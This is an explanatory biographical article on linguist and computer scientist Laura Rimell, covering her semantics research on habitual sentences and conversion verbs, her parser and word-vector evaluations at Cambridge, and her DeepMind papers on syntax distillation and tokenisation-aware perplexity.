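# Laura Rimell: from linguistics to research on language models and their risks

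## Who is Laura Rimell, and what did she study as a linguist?

Laura Rimell is a linguist and computer scientist who moved from the theory of sentence meaning to research on language models. She trained at New York University (NYU), where she was writing on the theory of meaning by 2004 and completed a PhD dissertation in 2012. She had already begun computational work before finishing the doctorate. Her page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on computers and language, lists work with the computer scientist Stephen Clark from 2008 onwards. In 2016 she was at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. She later joined DeepMind, Google's AI research company, where she published on language models and co-wrote a 2021 report on their risks with 22 others.

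Her computational work is in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. A program computes it from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words or word pieces and can use those probabilities to generate text.

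In her early research, Rimell used the usual method of theoretical linguistics rather than any of these tools. The method is to construct sentences that differ in one small respect, ask speakers which sound natural, and look for a grammar that predicts their answers.

### Habitual sentences

Rimell (2004), in *Habitual Sentences and Generic Quantification*, studied sentences such as "Mary drinks beer", which generalise over many occasions without a word like "often" or "usually". How many occasions are needed for such a sentence to be true depends on the conversation. If someone asks what Mary might want with dinner, "Mary drinks beer" means that she usually does. If someone has just called her a teetotaller, a speaker who has seen her drink one beer can use the same sentence to contradict them.

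The most common analysis at the time put a silent adverb into these sentences. An adverb such as "usually" has a logic in three parts: the adverb itself, a restrictor that fixes which situations count, and a remainder that describes what happens in them. "Mary usually drinks beer when she's at Dempsey's Pub" thus means that in most situations where Mary is at the pub, she drinks beer. On the standard view "Mary drinks beer" has the same form, with an unpronounced adverb GEN, meaning roughly "generally", and a restrictor C that the hearer gets from the context:

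GEN s [C(s)] [Mary drinks beer in s]

There were decent reasons to believe this. "Jane walks to work" means much the same as "Jane generally walks to work". And in "Mary eats green beans when she's hungry", the "when" clause looks like a restrictor, which ought to have an adverb to restrict.

Rimell's objection rests on the article "a". "Mary drinks a beer" is a distinctly odd way to state a habit. Other linguists had often remarked on this, but she argued that they had missed what it implied for the silent adverb. If GEN worked like a spoken adverb, the sentence should have the following form:

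GEN s [C(s)] [for some beer x, Mary drinks x in s]

English speakers cannot use "Mary drinks a beer" to mean that, on suitable occasions, there is generally some beer or other that Mary drinks, although that would be a sensible thing to mean. If they understand the sentence as a habit at all, they take it to be about one particular beer, either a brand such as Heineken or a single glass that Mary somehow drinks again and again. Linguists say that "a beer" takes scope over the habit, meaning that the hearer first picks out the beer and then generalises about Mary. This also explains why "Mary drives a Toyota" sounds fine, since she can drive one car every day.

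The oddness alone does not refute the silent adverb. Richard Kayne, a syntactician at NYU, pointed out to Rimell that "Mary generally drinks a beer" is also somewhat odd. "Generally" describes a proportion of cases, and without context there are no cases to consider. A fair test needs a context that supplies the cases without stating them. In Rimell's test, Mary goes off to greet her friends at a party, and the host asks Bob what she would like to drink. Bob can reply that he isn't sure, "but she usually drinks a beer". He cannot naturally reply "but she drinks a beer", although a silent "generally" should work as well here as the spoken "usually". This contrast is her best evidence, but it is delicate. She noted that many speakers would rather say "has a beer" in any case, and invited them to substitute it.

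The odd words become acceptable when the sentence or the conversation explicitly introduces a set of situations. "Mary drinks a beer when she's upset" is fine, and so is "She drinks a pint of beer" as an answer to the question of what Mary does when she gets home. Rimell concluded that hearers can supply either the adverb or the restrictor if they are given the other, but can't supply both. "Mary drinks beer" contains neither, so its habitual meaning has to come from something else.

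Rimell argued that habitual meaning comes from the verb, and that the English simple present is two forms that sound alike. One contains a silent affix, HAB, which makes the verb habitual. The other is bare, refers to a complete event, and depends on an expression that ranges over situations. "When Mary drinks a beer, her friends always get upset" has the bare form, because it means that her friends get upset each time she drinks a beer, not that her habit of drinking beer upsets them.

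For the meaning of HAB she suggested an operator from the semanticist Greg Carlson's 1977 dissertation. Carlson distinguished individuals from their stages, which are slices of an individual in space and time. HAB generalises from stages to the individual, so "Mary runs" is true if there are enough Mary-stages that run. How many is enough depends on the context, which fits the teetotaller case. "Mary drinks beer" then needs enough Mary-stages that drink some beer. In "Mary drinks a beer", however, the object has to move to a position above HAB before the hearer can interpret it:

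for some beer x, [there are enough Mary-stages that drink stages of x]

That is the strange reading about a single beer. The derivation depends on Rimell's assumption, which she did not argue for at length, that HAB sits low in the sentence's syntax and that the object has no place to take scope beneath it. She also predicted from this assumption that other quantified objects should behave like "a beer". For example, at a police station, "he always eats every donut" is a reasonable complaint about a greedy new colleague, but "he eats every donut" is not.

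A silent affix is easy to postulate, so it helps to find a language in which it is pronounced. Czech and Slovak have a verbal suffix, -va-, that does what HAB is supposed to do. In Czech, *Karel hrál hokej* can mean that Karel was playing hockey at that moment, whereas *Karel hrával hokej* can only mean that he played regularly. The suffix also sounds odd with the same objects as HAB. In Slovak, *Mária písavala listy*, "Maria regularly wrote letters", is acceptable, but the same sentence with *dva listy*, "two letters", is odd. (Slovak has no indefinite article, so a numeral is used in place of "a".) "Two letters" is acceptable with a verb form that presents the writing as complete. The Slovak judgements came from one informant, Stefan Benus.

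Rimell acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect. In her account of English, "usually" and "every day" go with the bare verb. In Czech and Slovak, the -va- form can also occur with such expressions, so "Maria regularly wrote two letters every day" is acceptable with the suffix. She cited a corpus study in which about three quarters of Czech -va- verbs appeared without such an expression, and left the difference for further work.

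Evidence from other languages makes that difference look more serious. In *Quantification in event semantics* (2018), Alexeyenko observes that the Hindi/Urdu habitual ending -taa must appear when a sentence contains "every day", and that the same is true of the habitual marker -na in Ewe, a West African language. English "used to" can also occur with "every day". Alexeyenko infers that a theory should give the habitual marker one meaning, with or without an adverb. The argument is not aimed specifically at Rimell, but it counts against her division of the simple present into two forms.

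It does not overturn her main conclusion. Alexeyenko lists her among several linguists who reject the silent adverb, and agrees with them. In the version Alexeyenko defends, a habit is one large event made up of smaller ones. "John smokes a cigarette" is odd because a single cigarette has to last through the whole event. Adding "every morning" divides the large event into parts and allows each part its own cigarette, so one habitual marker can work in both sentences. Cohen (2013) keeps the silent quantifier, but proposes that it enters the sentence through a shift in the type of meaning, unlike a spoken adverb, and that this is why it takes narrow scope beneath "a cigarette". All of these accounts have to explain the party contrast, which is not enough by itself to show whether HAB or Cohen's quantifier is right.

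### Nouns that become verbs

Rimell's dissertation was also about meaning that no audible part of the word carries. NYU (2016) lists it as *Nominal Roots as Event Predicates in English Denominal Conversion Verbs*. Conversion changes a word's category without adding an ending, as when the noun "bottle" becomes the verb "to bottle". The puzzle is how the verb gets its meaning. Baeskow's *Reflections on Noun-to-Verb Conversion In English* illustrates it with "John bought a bottle of wine", where the word refers to a thing, and "John bottled the wine", where it describes an event.

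One traditional answer is that the verb contains a silent ending comparable to the -ize of "crystallize". Many syntacticians now prefer to say that the word's core, its root, is neither noun nor verb until the grammar places it in a noun's or a verb's position. They then have to decide what the root means on its own. An earlier NYU dissertation, Levinson's *The Roots of Verbs* (2007), argued that the roots of one class of verbs, implicit creation verbs, are predicates of individuals, meaning that they are true of things. Rimell's title suggests a different view of conversion verbs, that their noun roots are true of events. On that reading, the root in "John bottled the wine" would describe the act of bottling rather than the bottle.

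In *Deverbal zero-nominalization and verb classes*, Iordăchioaia, Schweitzer and colleagues (2020) credit Rimell's dissertation and a well-known 1979 article by Eve and Herbert Clark with showing that any noun can in principle become a verb, if the context is right and speaker and hearer share the necessary knowledge. They repeat the Clarks' examples of "He wristed the ball over the net" and a sister who "Houdini'd her way" out of a locked closet.

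The proviso matters because linguists disagree about how freely nouns can be converted into verbs. In *Noun-verb conversion between the poles of predictability and idiosyncrasy*, Baeskow (2022) criticises theories in which syntax alone decides what a noun can do as a verb, because they also allow meaningless sentences such as "the sinks dogged the boat". Baeskow argues that a noun such as "helicopter" or "postcard" calls up a typical situation, and that much of the verb's meaning follows from what people normally do with the thing. This criticism applies less to a claim that makes shared knowledge a condition of conversion than to a purely syntactic one.

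The dissertation is also cited for a point about method. If a root has no category of its own, it makes little sense to ask whether "tunnel" is basically a noun or a verb. But it still makes sense to ask which use English speakers adopted first, and dictionaries record the answer regardless of which theory of word formation one holds.

### Predicting which use came first

Rimell used that historical record as the standard for judging results when she returned to conversion with computational methods. In *Predicting the Direction of Derivation in English Conversion*, Kisselew, Rimell and colleagues (2016) asked whether present-day text contains enough evidence to identify a word's older use. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates "tunnel" to about 1440 as a noun and 1577 as a verb, while it dates "drive" to about 900 as a verb and 1697 as a noun. The team used a lexical database to find 1,044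 words that went from noun to verb and 948 that went from verb to noun.

They tested whether the newer use is rarer than the older one and whether its meaning is more specific. To test rarity, they counted nouns and verbs in 2.36 billion words of British text that software had labelled by part of speech. A check by hand found that 85% of the labels were correct. To test specificity, they built two vectors for each word, one from its uses as a noun and one from its uses as a verb. Each vector had 10,000 numbers, which measured how strongly the word was associated with each of the 10,000 most common content words, based on the five words on either side of it.

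A word with a specific meaning should occur in a narrow range of contexts. The team measured this in two ways, after scaling the numbers w₁, w₂, … in each vector to add up to 1. Entropy, −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, is low when a few contexts dominate. Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/nᵢ), is high when the vector is very different from n, the average over about 28,000 words. Common words tend to have fuller vectors, which could be mistaken for a difference in meaning, so the team used the same number of examples to build both vectors in a pair. "Tunnel" occurs 38,967 times as a noun and 2,949 times as a verb, so they used 2,949 examples of each.

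The percentages are the shares of words for which each measure picked the right direction:

| Measure | Noun to verb | Verb to noun | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess that the noun came first | 100% | 0% | 52.4% |
| Entropy | 50.1% | 75.5% | 62.2% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 53.8% | 76.7% | 64.6% |
| Frequency | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.3% |
| All three measures combined | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

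Frequency works well when the noun came first and poorly when the verb did, while specificity shows the opposite pattern. To test whether this merely reflected general differences between nouns and verbs, Kisselew and colleagues adjusted the measures for each part of speech and ran the test again. The combined accuracy barely changed, from 76.8% to 77.0%.

The asymmetry bears on the dispute about roots. If a silent ending turned nouns into verbs by adding meaning, the verbs should be more specific than the nouns, but by these measures that is true only about half the time. This is what one would expect if noun and verb both come from a root without a category. When verbs become nouns, the newer nouns usually are more specific, as a theory of silent endings predicts. The team concluded that the two directions may need different theories.

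They also offered a tentative explanation for the frequencies. A verb made from a noun can mean almost anything connected with that noun, which encourages one-off coinages that stay rare. A noun made from a verb usually names the event or its result, as "an address" does. Because this meaning is so regular, the noun can catch on and become more common than the verb it came from.

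## What did her research at Cambridge test, and what did it find?

Rimell did much of her Cambridge research with Stephen Clark, who had built the C&C parser with James Curran. In 2008 she and Clark adapted it to questions. Two larger studies followed, one on parsers and one on word vectors. In each, the researchers picked a grammatical construction that programs ought to handle, collected examples from real text, and measured how often the programs got them right.

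### Unbounded dependencies

By 2009 the best parsers scored above 90% on the standard measure, Parseval, so parsing looked nearly solved. Parseval compares a parser's output with analyses that people have made by hand, usually of newspaper sentences from a collection called the Penn Treebank. It counts constituents, groups of words that form a grammatical unit, such as "the old dog". Precision (P) is the share of the parser's constituents that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the hand-marked constituents that the parser finds. The F-score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

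A score like this is an average over mostly easy cases, so it can hide errors on harder ones. In *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) examined unbounded dependencies, which are grammatical links between two words that any amount of text may separate. In the phrase "the fragment that he carries with him", from one of their sentences, "fragment" is the object of "carries", although it stands before the verb and outside its clause. A writer can keep widening the gap, as in "the fragment that she said he carries" and "the fragment that they think she said he carries".

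Such links make up less than 1% of all the links between words in a text. If the figure were 0.5%, a parser that missed all of them but got everything else right would still find 99.5% of the links. But the team estimated that more than 10% of sentences contain such a link, so this parser would make a mistake in more than one sentence in ten.

The team collected about 100 sentences for each of seven constructions and kept 80 of each, 560 in all, for the test. The questions came from TREC, a series of question-answering evaluations. The rest came from the Penn Treebank, excluding the newspaper sections that many of the parsers had used as training data. A search program found candidates, and the researchers checked them by hand and marked only the dependency being tested.

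They ran five parsers. C&C and Enju use grammars that represent unbounded dependencies directly. RASP and the Stanford parser do not, but RASP was popular in applications and Stanford was typical of parsers that learn from the Treebank. The fifth system, DCU, adds missing links to the output of another parser. The score was recall alone, the percentage of the marked dependencies that each parser found:

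| Construction | Example | C&C | Enju | Stanford | DCU | RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative | the paper which I wrote | 59.3 | 47.3 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| Reduced object relative | the paper I wrote | 62.6 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 41.8 | 1.1 |
| Subject relative | the instrument that measures depth | 80.0 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Free relative | I heard what she said | 72.6 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 17.9 |
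| Object question | What did you eat? | 27.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Right node raising | Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 49.4 | 47.1 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 34.5 |
| Subject of an embedded clause | the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters | 22.4 | 32.9 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| All | | 53.6 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 25.3 |

C&C also has a separate model for questions. With this model, the parser found 81.2% of the dependencies in object questions and 59.7% overall, the best result in the study.

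Differences in notation probably don't explain these low scores. Each parser labels links in its own way, so the team had to compare much of the output by hand, and it scored fairly generously, giving credit when a parser divided a link into two smaller ones that together gave the right answer. The test also doesn't seem to have favoured C&C, which Clark had co-written and which uses a type of grammar Steedman had developed. Enju, which came from other researchers and uses a different type of grammar, did about equally well.

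Subjects of embedded clauses were the hardest, with a best score of 32.9%. They also had the longest average distance between the linked words, at seven words. Distance doesn't explain everything, because RASP and Stanford found almost no reduced relatives, where the average was only 3.4 words. Stanford did better when the clause began with "which" or "that", so it probably relied on the pronoun as a signal. Object questions posed a different problem. C&C's grammar could represent them, and its score nearly tripled once it had a statistical model suited to questions.

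Rimell and colleagues examined C&C's mistakes on the sentences they had set aside for practice, where it missed 59 of 174 dependencies. C&C first gives each word a category, which states what the word can combine with, and then assembles the sentence. In 24 cases, a key word got the wrong category. For example, if the parser treats "submit" in "these testaments that I would submit here" as a verb without an object, it can't link "testaments" to "submit" as its object. In half of these cases, the right category was available but the statistical model picked another. In some of the rest, the parser could not have got it right. For example, "shadows that they imagined were Apaches" needs a category for "imagined" that never occurred with that word in the training data.

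Another 21 errors came from attaching a phrase to the wrong word. In one sentence, a man carries in buckets of water "from the spring which he poured into the copper boiler", and C&C parsed "spring" as the object of "poured". The remaining 14 errors were connected with other mistakes in the same sentence.

The team argued that a parser's failures on rare sentences matter, and gave the example of the object question "What do frogs eat?" A system that reads this as "What eats frogs?" will answer "Herons", and no user will accept the rarity of object questions as an excuse. The team expected these failures to matter more as parsers improved, because an odd mistake is more disturbing in a system that otherwise seems human. They suggested collecting extra training examples for each difficult construction.

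The study had left out dependency parsers, which link each word directly to the word it depends on. Their links are local, so it is not obvious how to recover a long-distance link from them. Rimell addressed this problem with Joakim Nivre, Ryan McDonald and Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez in *Evaluation of Dependency Parsers on Unbounded Dependencies* (2010). They tested two dependency parsers, MSTParser and MaltParser, and added simple rules that infer the long link from the local ones. In "the book that she read", for instance, if a parser links "that" to "read" as its object and "read" to "book" as its modifier, a rule can infer that she read the book. With these rules the parsers found roughly half of the dependencies, only slightly fewer than C&C and Enju. This weakens the case for a specialised grammar, since the simpler parsers' output already contained much of the necessary information.

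### From grammar to meaning: RELPRON

A parser can establish that "planets" is the object of "detects" in "device that detects planets", but not that the phrase describes a telescope. Word vectors capture some meaning, but only for single words. Most longer phrases are too rare for a program to compute a vector from their contexts, so it has to build one from the vectors of the words and the grammar that joins them, a process called composition.

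Existing tests of composition mostly used either phrases of two or three content words, such as "large number", or whole sentences with a single similarity score. The short phrases contained hardly any grammar, and researchers could not tell from the sentence scores which part of the grammar had caused a failure. Like the parser study, *RELPRON* (Rimell, Maillard and colleagues, 2017) concentrated on relative clauses. In its test, a program receives a term, such as "wisdom", and has to rank a long list of descriptions so that the ones for that term, such as "quality that experience teaches", come first.

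Dictionaries contained few short definitions in this form, so the team made the descriptions from ordinary sentences. They began with nouns that often head relative clauses, such as "device" and "person", and used the lexical database WordNet to find more specific terms for each. Then they ran C&C over Wikipedia and the British National Corpus to extract combinations of subject, verb and object. For example, "astronomer uses telescope" became "device that astronomer uses".

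Most of the results were useless, and Rimell and Clark selected the good ones by hand. A description had to apply mainly or typically to its term. They rejected "player that wins tournament" for "golfer", because other players win tournaments too. They rejected "person that tavern serves" for "traveler" but accepted "person that hotel accommodates", because hotels exist to accommodate travellers. They examined 284 candidate terms and kept 138, with 1,087 descriptions under 15 head nouns. They used 73 of the terms, with 569 descriptions, for testing and the rest for development.

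The researchers deliberately used the same head noun for several terms. "Telescope", "watch" and "pipe" are all devices, so a program can't succeed merely by noticing that a telescope is a device. They also deliberately included misleading descriptions, such as "organization that team joins", which contains the word "team" but describes a division.

The programs ranked descriptions by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. To score a ranking, take each rank that holds a correct description and work out what share of the descriptions down to that point are correct. The mean of these shares is the average precision for the term. Suppose a term has three correct descriptions and a program puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 4. The average precision is

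(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81.

Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of this figure over all the terms. A perfect ranking scores 1.

### Adding vectors and multiplying matrices

The simplest way to compose a phrase is to add up the vectors of its words:

device + detect + planet

This is plainly inadequate on linguistic grounds, because it ignores the word "that" and the order of the words, so "device that detects planets" and "device that planets detect" get the same vector.

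The alternative treats some words as functions. An adjective such as "red" takes one noun meaning and returns another. If nouns are vectors, then "red" can be a matrix, a square table of numbers that turns the vector for "car" into one for "red car". A transitive verb takes two nouns, so it needs a three-dimensional block of numbers, and a relative pronoun needs a four-dimensional one. Mathematicians call these arrays tensors. Their size is a practical problem because, with the 100-number vectors used in this study, a matrix has 10,000 entries and a four-dimensional tensor has 100 million.

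The team therefore simplified. They gave each verb two matrices, one for its subject and one for its object. To learn the object matrix for "detect", they computed vectors for pairs such as "detect planet" directly from the contexts in which those pairs occurred in Wikipedia. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best turned the vector for each object into the vector for the pair. With verbs in this form, a three-dimensional tensor was enough for the pronoun, and a still simpler version used two matrices. In the table, capitals stand for matrices and tensors:

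| Method | Vector for "device that detects planets" | MAP on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Verb matrix plus head noun | device + DETECT(planet) | 0.497 |
| Addition | device + detect + planet | 0.472 |
| Two verb matrices | DETECT₁(device) + DETECT₂(planet) | 0.433 |
| Two pronoun matrices | THAT₁(device) + THAT₂(DETECT(planet)) | 0.387 |
| Pronoun tensor | THAT(device, DETECT(planet)) | 0.354 |

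The difference between the first two methods is not statistically significant, so plain addition did as well as any other method. The methods that explicitly modelled the word "that" did worst.

This could mean that relative pronouns are not functions of this kind, or that the programs had too few examples to learn them. The results favour the second explanation. The Wikipedia text supplied 222,000 different subject relatives, like "device that detects planets", but only 8,000 object relatives, like "device that astronomer uses". On the development set, the method with two pronoun matrices scored 0.570 on subject relatives but only 0.428 on object relatives, while addition, which learns nothing about the pronoun, scored 0.571 and 0.574.

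Addition also works well because, in this task, the noun inside the clause often reveals the answer, as "ancestry" does in "organization that claims ancestry", a description of a family. On the development set, the vector for the noun inside the clause scored 0.347 by itself. Adding the head noun raised the score to 0.450, and adding the verb as well raised it to 0.496. A program can therefore get most of this score by finding words on the same topic.

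Grammar matters more when topic alone can't identify the right description. For "batter", the top two answers from addition were "player that walks batter" and "player that strikes batter", both of which describe a pitcher. The methods with a single verb matrix and with two pronoun matrices made the same mistake. The pronoun tensor, which had the lowest score overall, moved such descriptions a few places down the list, which is a small effect but the kind one would want from a model of grammar.

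Some of the errors had little to do with composition. The term "form" was meant in the sense of a document, but the word has so many other senses that its average precision was 0.01. Other wrong answers were quite reasonable, such as "building that sells popcorn" for a pub. Rimell and colleagues concluded that addition was unlikely to score much above 0.5, and that real progress would need methods that used more knowledge about language.

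### Relations between words

Rimell also studied how vectors represent relations between single words. In a well-known finding, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", which suggests that the difference between two vectors encodes a relation. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested this on 12,458 word pairs covering 15 relations. When every pair belonged to one of nine known relations, a classifier given only these differences reached an F-score of 0.97. When the researchers mixed in random pairs, its precision on parts and wholes fell to 0.13. Adding deliberately wrong pairs to its training data raised that precision to 0.95.

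Word vectors have trouble distinguishing opposites, because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts. Rimell, Mabona and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Negate Adjectives with Bilinear Models*, trained a neural network to turn an adjective's vector into that of its opposite. The network also received the average vector of related words, such as other temperature words for "hot", so that it could reverse the meaning but keep the topic. On adjectives from a graduate admissions test, its first answer was a correct opposite 66% of the time, while no other model in the comparison reached 40%.

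### The same tests after large language models

Later language models scored much higher on RELPRON than the models tested in 2016. Sullivan (2025), in *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling*, blanked out the term in sentences such as "a device that astronomers use is a telescope" and ranked descriptions by the probability the model gave the missing word. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.667 in its smaller version and 0.768 in its larger one. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2016 because the ranking method was different.

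Rimell's team may still have been right to expect progress from linguistic knowledge, even though BERT has no built-in grammar. When Sullivan trained the smaller BERT from scratch on about 508 million words, less than a sixth of the original amount, it scored only 0.193 on a subset of 421 descriptions. A model given logical representations of the sentences instead of the words scored 0.651 on the same subset, after training on slightly less data. Explicit grammar helped a great deal when training text was limited, and the original BERT made up for its absence by training on much more text.

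Research on unbounded dependencies has changed more. Language models do not normally output a parse that can be compared with a hand-marked one, so researchers study their predictions or internal workings instead. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) describes experiments that transfer the internal mechanism for one construction with such a dependency into a sentence of another type. The models then tended to behave as if the second sentence contained the dependency too, which suggests that they had learned something general. Evidence from retraining is less consistent. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites a study in which extra examples of one construction did not help an older kind of neural network with others. If that holds more widely, the training data proposed in 2009 would have to cover each construction separately.

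Language models still misunderstood some difficult sentences in 2025. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested comprehension of seven difficult structures. GPT-5 answered 46.8% of questions correctly on garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis, and 93.7% on the other structures.

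*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduces a test of 360 sentences with relative clauses inside one another. It pairs plausible sentences with implausible ones, so a model can't rely on guessing what usually happens. Models that reason step by step were more accurate, but they still sometimes chose the plausible reading over the one the grammar required. RELPRON has no such pairs, and the plausible match is usually the right one. A high score on RELPRON is therefore better evidence that a model knows which words go together than that it has used the grammar.

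## What did she research about language models at DeepMind?

Rimell probably moved from Cambridge to DeepMind between the middle of 2017 and June 2019. Her profile on Cambridge's talks website gives the university as her affiliation and 18 June 2017 as the date of her last login. The earliest paper that lists her at DeepMind is from June 2019, and her ACL Anthology page has no entries for 2018. The latest dated record of her is the June 2023 version of *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022), which still lists her at DeepMind. Neither the Anthology nor a separate database of computer science authors has anything by her after 2023 or gives a current employer.

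Her first DeepMind papers examined whether programs that learn from large amounts of text still benefit from explicit grammar, a question RELPRON had raised.

### Teaching grammar to faster models

An LSTM, a common type of language model in 2019, processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) also builds the sentence's grammatical tree as it goes, and combines the words of each finished phrase into one vector. It learns much of grammar from less text than an LSTM, but can take ten times as long to train because its calculations differ from sentence to sentence and are poorly suited to graphics chips.

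In *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The team trained an RNNG as the teacher on 600,000 Wikipedia sentences, about a fifth of their collection, and then trained an LSTM as the student on the whole collection.

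One sentence in the paper begins "Parts of the river valley" and continues with "have". Ordinary training rewards the LSTM only for predicting "have". The RNNG also gives fairly high probabilities to "are" and "meander", which agree with the plural "parts", and low ones to "has" and "is". The student's target is a mixture:

target(w) = α · teacher(w) + (1 − α) · [1 if w is the actual next word, otherwise 0]

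If α is 0.5, "have" gets at least half of the probability, and the rest carries information about which other words the grammar allows.

The test used pairs of sentences such as "the farmer the parents love swims" and "the farmer the parents love swim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pairs covered 15 constructions, and the team averaged each model's scores over ten training runs:

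| Model | Training text | All constructions | Sentences like "the farmer the parents love swims" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | All | 85% | 70% |
| LSTM with an LSTM teacher | All | 86% | 74% |
| RNNG | One fifth | 85% | 93% |
| LSTM with an RNNG teacher | All | 89% | 77% |
| People | | 88% | 82% |

An LSTM teacher raised the average by only one point, so most of the improvement came from the RNNG's grammar. The student still did much worse than its teacher on sentences like the one about the farmer, which contain the same kind of clause that two of the parsers had failed on in 2009. But it scored 92% on words such as "ever", which need a negative earlier in the sentence, compared with 53% for the RNNG.

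The student's perplexity was slightly worse than the ordinary LSTM's, at 56.7 compared with 53.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The student trained five times as fast as an RNNG, but only half as fast as an LSTM without a teacher.

Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, applied the idea to BERT. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words and uses the text on both sides of the blank, whereas an RNNG uses only the text before it. In "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", an RNNG would favour "bark" as well as "chase", although dogs can't bark a cat. The team therefore trained a second RNNG that read from right to left, and combined the two:

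P(w | left, right) ∝ P(w | left) · P(w | right) / P(w)

Dividing by P(w), the word's overall frequency, stops common words from getting credit for being common twice.

These teachers learned from 3.6 million sentences, about 3% of BERT's training text. On six tasks with structured answers, such as parse trees, BERT made between 2% and 21% fewer errors than before. Errors fell most in assigning words the kind of grammatical categories that C&C uses, where accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.2%. They fell by only 2.2% in working out who did what to whom. LSTM teachers mostly made BERT worse, which again suggests that the grammar caused the gains.

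On GLUE, a collection of tests that mostly require a single classification, the average score fell slightly, from 80.3 to 80.0. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 53.1 to 55.3, but the average of the other seven tests fell from 84.2 to 83.5. Kuncoro and colleagues suspected that those tests depend more on word meaning than on grammar, and that teachers trained on so little text had slightly weakened BERT's representation of meaning. Grammar still helped a model trained on plenty of text, but mainly on tasks that require it. The method also needs an accurate parser to supply the teachers' trees, which may not exist for languages other than English.

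### One string, many tokenisations

Rimell wrote one of her DeepMind papers with just one co-author, Kris Cao, so it probably reflects her own thinking more directly than the larger collaborations do. The paper is about tokenisation, in which a program called a tokeniser cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads and predicts.

A tokeniser can usually cut the same string in several ways. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, give the example of "unionizable", which can be "union-izable" (able to form a union) or "un-ion-izable" (impossible to ionise). A language model gives a probability to each sequence of tokens, t, and not directly to the text, x. The probability of the text is therefore the sum over all the sequences that spell it:

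p(x) = Σ p(t)

Common practice is to count only the sequence that the tokeniser ranks first. To see the difference, suppose that there are just three ways to cut "unionizable", with these invented probabilities:

| Tokenisation | Language model's probability, p | Tokeniser's probability, q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| union + izable | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| un + ionizable | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
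| un + ion + izable | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The word's true probability is 0.0020 + 0.0003 + 0.0002 = 0.0025, but common practice gives 0.0020. For a single word, perplexity is 1/p, so the model scores 500 when it should score 400. If a worse tokeniser ranked "un + ion + izable" first, the same model would score 5,000.

The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can add up their probabilities for a whole document. Cao and Rimell instead estimated the sum by importance sampling. They drew tokenisations at random according to the tokeniser's probabilities, q, and averaged p/q. Dividing by q corrects for some tokenisations being drawn more often than others. In the example, half of the draws give 0.004 and half give 0.001, so the average approaches the correct sum, 0.0025.

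This works badly if the tokeniser keeps drawing the same few tokenisations. Cao and Rimell therefore tried drawing without repeats, with adjusted weights, and always including the tokeniser's first choice. A simpler alternative was to add up the probabilities of the tokeniser's 128 highest-ranked tokenisations. That can only underestimate the full sum, but it performed well.

Repeated words caused another difficulty. A word is normally much easier to predict once it has occurred in a document. On abstracts of scientific papers, the average loss, −log p, was 9.9 for a word's first occurrence and 4.0 when the word was repeated as the same tokens. When it was repeated as different tokens, the loss was 14.9, higher than for a new word. The model had seen only one tokenisation of each text in training, which probably explains much of this increase. The estimates improved when Cao and Rimell split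 each word the same way throughout a document.

They trained one model on English news and another on German news, and tested both on news and on less familiar text. The table gives the usual perplexity and the lowest estimate from the methods that cut words consistently:

| Test text | One tokenisation | Many tokenisations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.56 | 0.3% |
| English news, another collection | 37.09 | 36.88 | 0.6% |
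| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 0.8% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 179.20 | 175.87 | 1.9% |
| German news | 37.16 | 37.08 | 0.2% |
| German Wikipedia | 66.08 | 65.63 | 0.7% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | 0.9% |

The gap was largest on text that was unlike the training data and unfamiliar to the tokeniser. It also tended to be larger when the tokeniser's probabilities were spread over many tokenisations, with a rank correlation of 0.57 in English and 0.49 in German. Even a gap of 1.9% is modest, but it could change which of two similar models scores better.

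The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the estimates are imperfect. The full sum includes the tokeniser's first choice, so the true perplexity can't be higher than the usual figure. But plain sampling gave 206.89 for the German web pages, against the usual 194.02, so that estimate must be too high.

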